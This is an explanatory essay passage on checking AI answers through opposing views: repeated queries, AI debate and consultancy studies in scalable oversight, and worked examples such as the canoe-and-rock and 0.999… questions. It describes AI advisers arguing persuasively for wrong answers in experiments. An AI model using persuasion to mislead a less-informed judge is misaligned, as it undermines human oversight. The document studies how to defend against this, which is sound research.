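A reader can also get an opposing view by asking the same question again, because a model sometimes gives a different answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, the incorrect ones named Germany, and each supported its answer with details about that country's universities and research institutes.

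People who saw passages that disagreed judged the AI less capable but understood the information better, especially when they saw two passages. In estimates for models of different accuracy, two passages helped comprehension more as the model became more accurate, while three had a negative effect. The comprehension test asked about the main answer and two supporting details, so it didn't directly measure how often people rejected a wrong answer. The experiment used only one question, which limits how far the results generalise.

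Contradictory answers are still useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the question about the Argentine salt flat wrong 63% of the time, so someone who asked it twice would get two wrong answers 40% of the time, two right ones 14%, and contradictory ones 47%. If the answers contradicted each other, she would know that one was wrong, but she would need another way to find out which was right.

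### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise better-informed AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less informed judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. A debater who leaves out an important fact risks having the opponent mention it.

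Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked whether each quotation was in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any arguments. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

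Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one adviser who argues for an answer that is right half the time. Jones and colleagues' experiments closely resemble consultancy. They note that Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers weakened the truth advantage in consultancy. In debate, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models led to more accurate judgments, because the debater with the right answer also became more persuasive.

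*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. If judges in consultancies had no general lean, then by the formulas above, 74% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, and comparing two arguments of that quality should give 82%. So most of the gain could come from having both arguments to compare, and little from the debaters' rebuttals. This is a rough estimate, because the judges could also ask questions in both formats.

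Debate doesn't always help judges reach the right answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that showing people written arguments and counterarguments didn't help them answer such questions. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges were more accurate on all of them with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics and logic.

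A verified quotation from a text the judge can't see gives her new information she can rely on. On a mathematics problem, she may already have all the information but lack the ability to use it, in which case she won't be able to follow another argument either. Lay readers often have this second problem and would have to rely on the indirect signs that Goldman describes, such as which side answers objections.

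*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on more everyday questions, using claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to one. Those who started out sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19 benefited less. Chatbots don't normally stage a debate, though, so users have to ask for the other side, and people who already find an answer convincing have little reason to ask.

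### An omission that the other side exposes

The hardest question in Jones and colleagues' trial run shows how an opposing argument can help. It asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a canoe on the pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water. Only 19% of students correctly answered that it goes down.

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer with this explanation: "The rock was in the canoe and is now in the water. Anything under water takes up space. The water it pushes aside has nowhere to go but up, so the level rises." The explanation doesn't contradict itself, and the rock does take up space under water, but it leaves out what happens to the canoe. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people missed six in ten omissions. This one is easy to miss because the question seems to be about the rock.

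An opponent could reply, "The canoe floats higher once the rock is gone, so it pushes aside less water." The reader now has to decide which of two opposing effects is larger. The defender could say that they cancel out, so the reader also needs numbers. Suppose the rock weighs 26 kilograms and has a volume of 10 litres. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and a litre of water weighs a kilogram, so the rock adds 26 litres to the water the canoe pushes aside. Once it sinks, the rock pushes aside only its own volume, 10 litres. That is 16 litres less, which lowers the level of a pool measuring 8 metres by 4 by half a millimetre.

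A reader who doesn't know the rule about floating objects can test the idea with an extreme case. If the rock were as small as a marble but as heavy as a person, it would push the canoe down a long way but take up almost no space at the bottom of the pool. She might never have thought of this if the opposing argument hadn't mentioned the canoe, because she would have had to notice the omission on her own. Once she saw that the two arguments disagreed, she could investigate why.

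### An objection to a right answer

Another question was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1. The two are equal, but the assistant was more persuasive when it argued that they aren't.

Suppose an AI correctly explains that one third is 0.333…, and that multiplying both by three gives 1 = 0.999…. An opponent could object that 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are all less than 1, and that adding another 9 always leaves a gap, so the number never reaches 1. The reader can confirm the first part of this objection, that a gap remains, for as many 9s as she likes, because every decimal with a finite number of 9s is less than 1.

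The mistake in the objection is to treat 0.999… as a finite decimal, when it has infinitely many 9s. Mathematicians define it as the number that 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on get closer and closer to. That number can't be a millionth less than 1, because 0.9999999 is already closer to 1 than that, and the same argument rules out any other gap. A reader who doesn't know the definition may find the objection more convincing than the proof, and may reject a right answer that she would have accepted if she had heard only the proof.

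An objection can identify a real mistake and still mislead. One question in the fourth experiment was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother or rougher than the ball. When GPT-5 argued for the right answer, it repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest on the shrunken Earth as about 0.15 millimetres, when it should be around 0.04. An opponent could truthfully point out this error while defending the wrong answer.

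Seeing objections does harm more often when the AI is usually right. Suppose that objections raise the share of wrong answers a reader rejects from 20% to 40%, and the share of right answers she rejects from 5% to 10%. She gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones (her d′ rises from 0.8 to 1.0). If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, she rejects 100 more wrong answers and 25 more right ones. If only 5% are wrong, she rejects 10 more wrong answers and about 48 more right ones. As with contradictions, an objection to an accurate model's answer is a better reason to look the answer up than to reject it.
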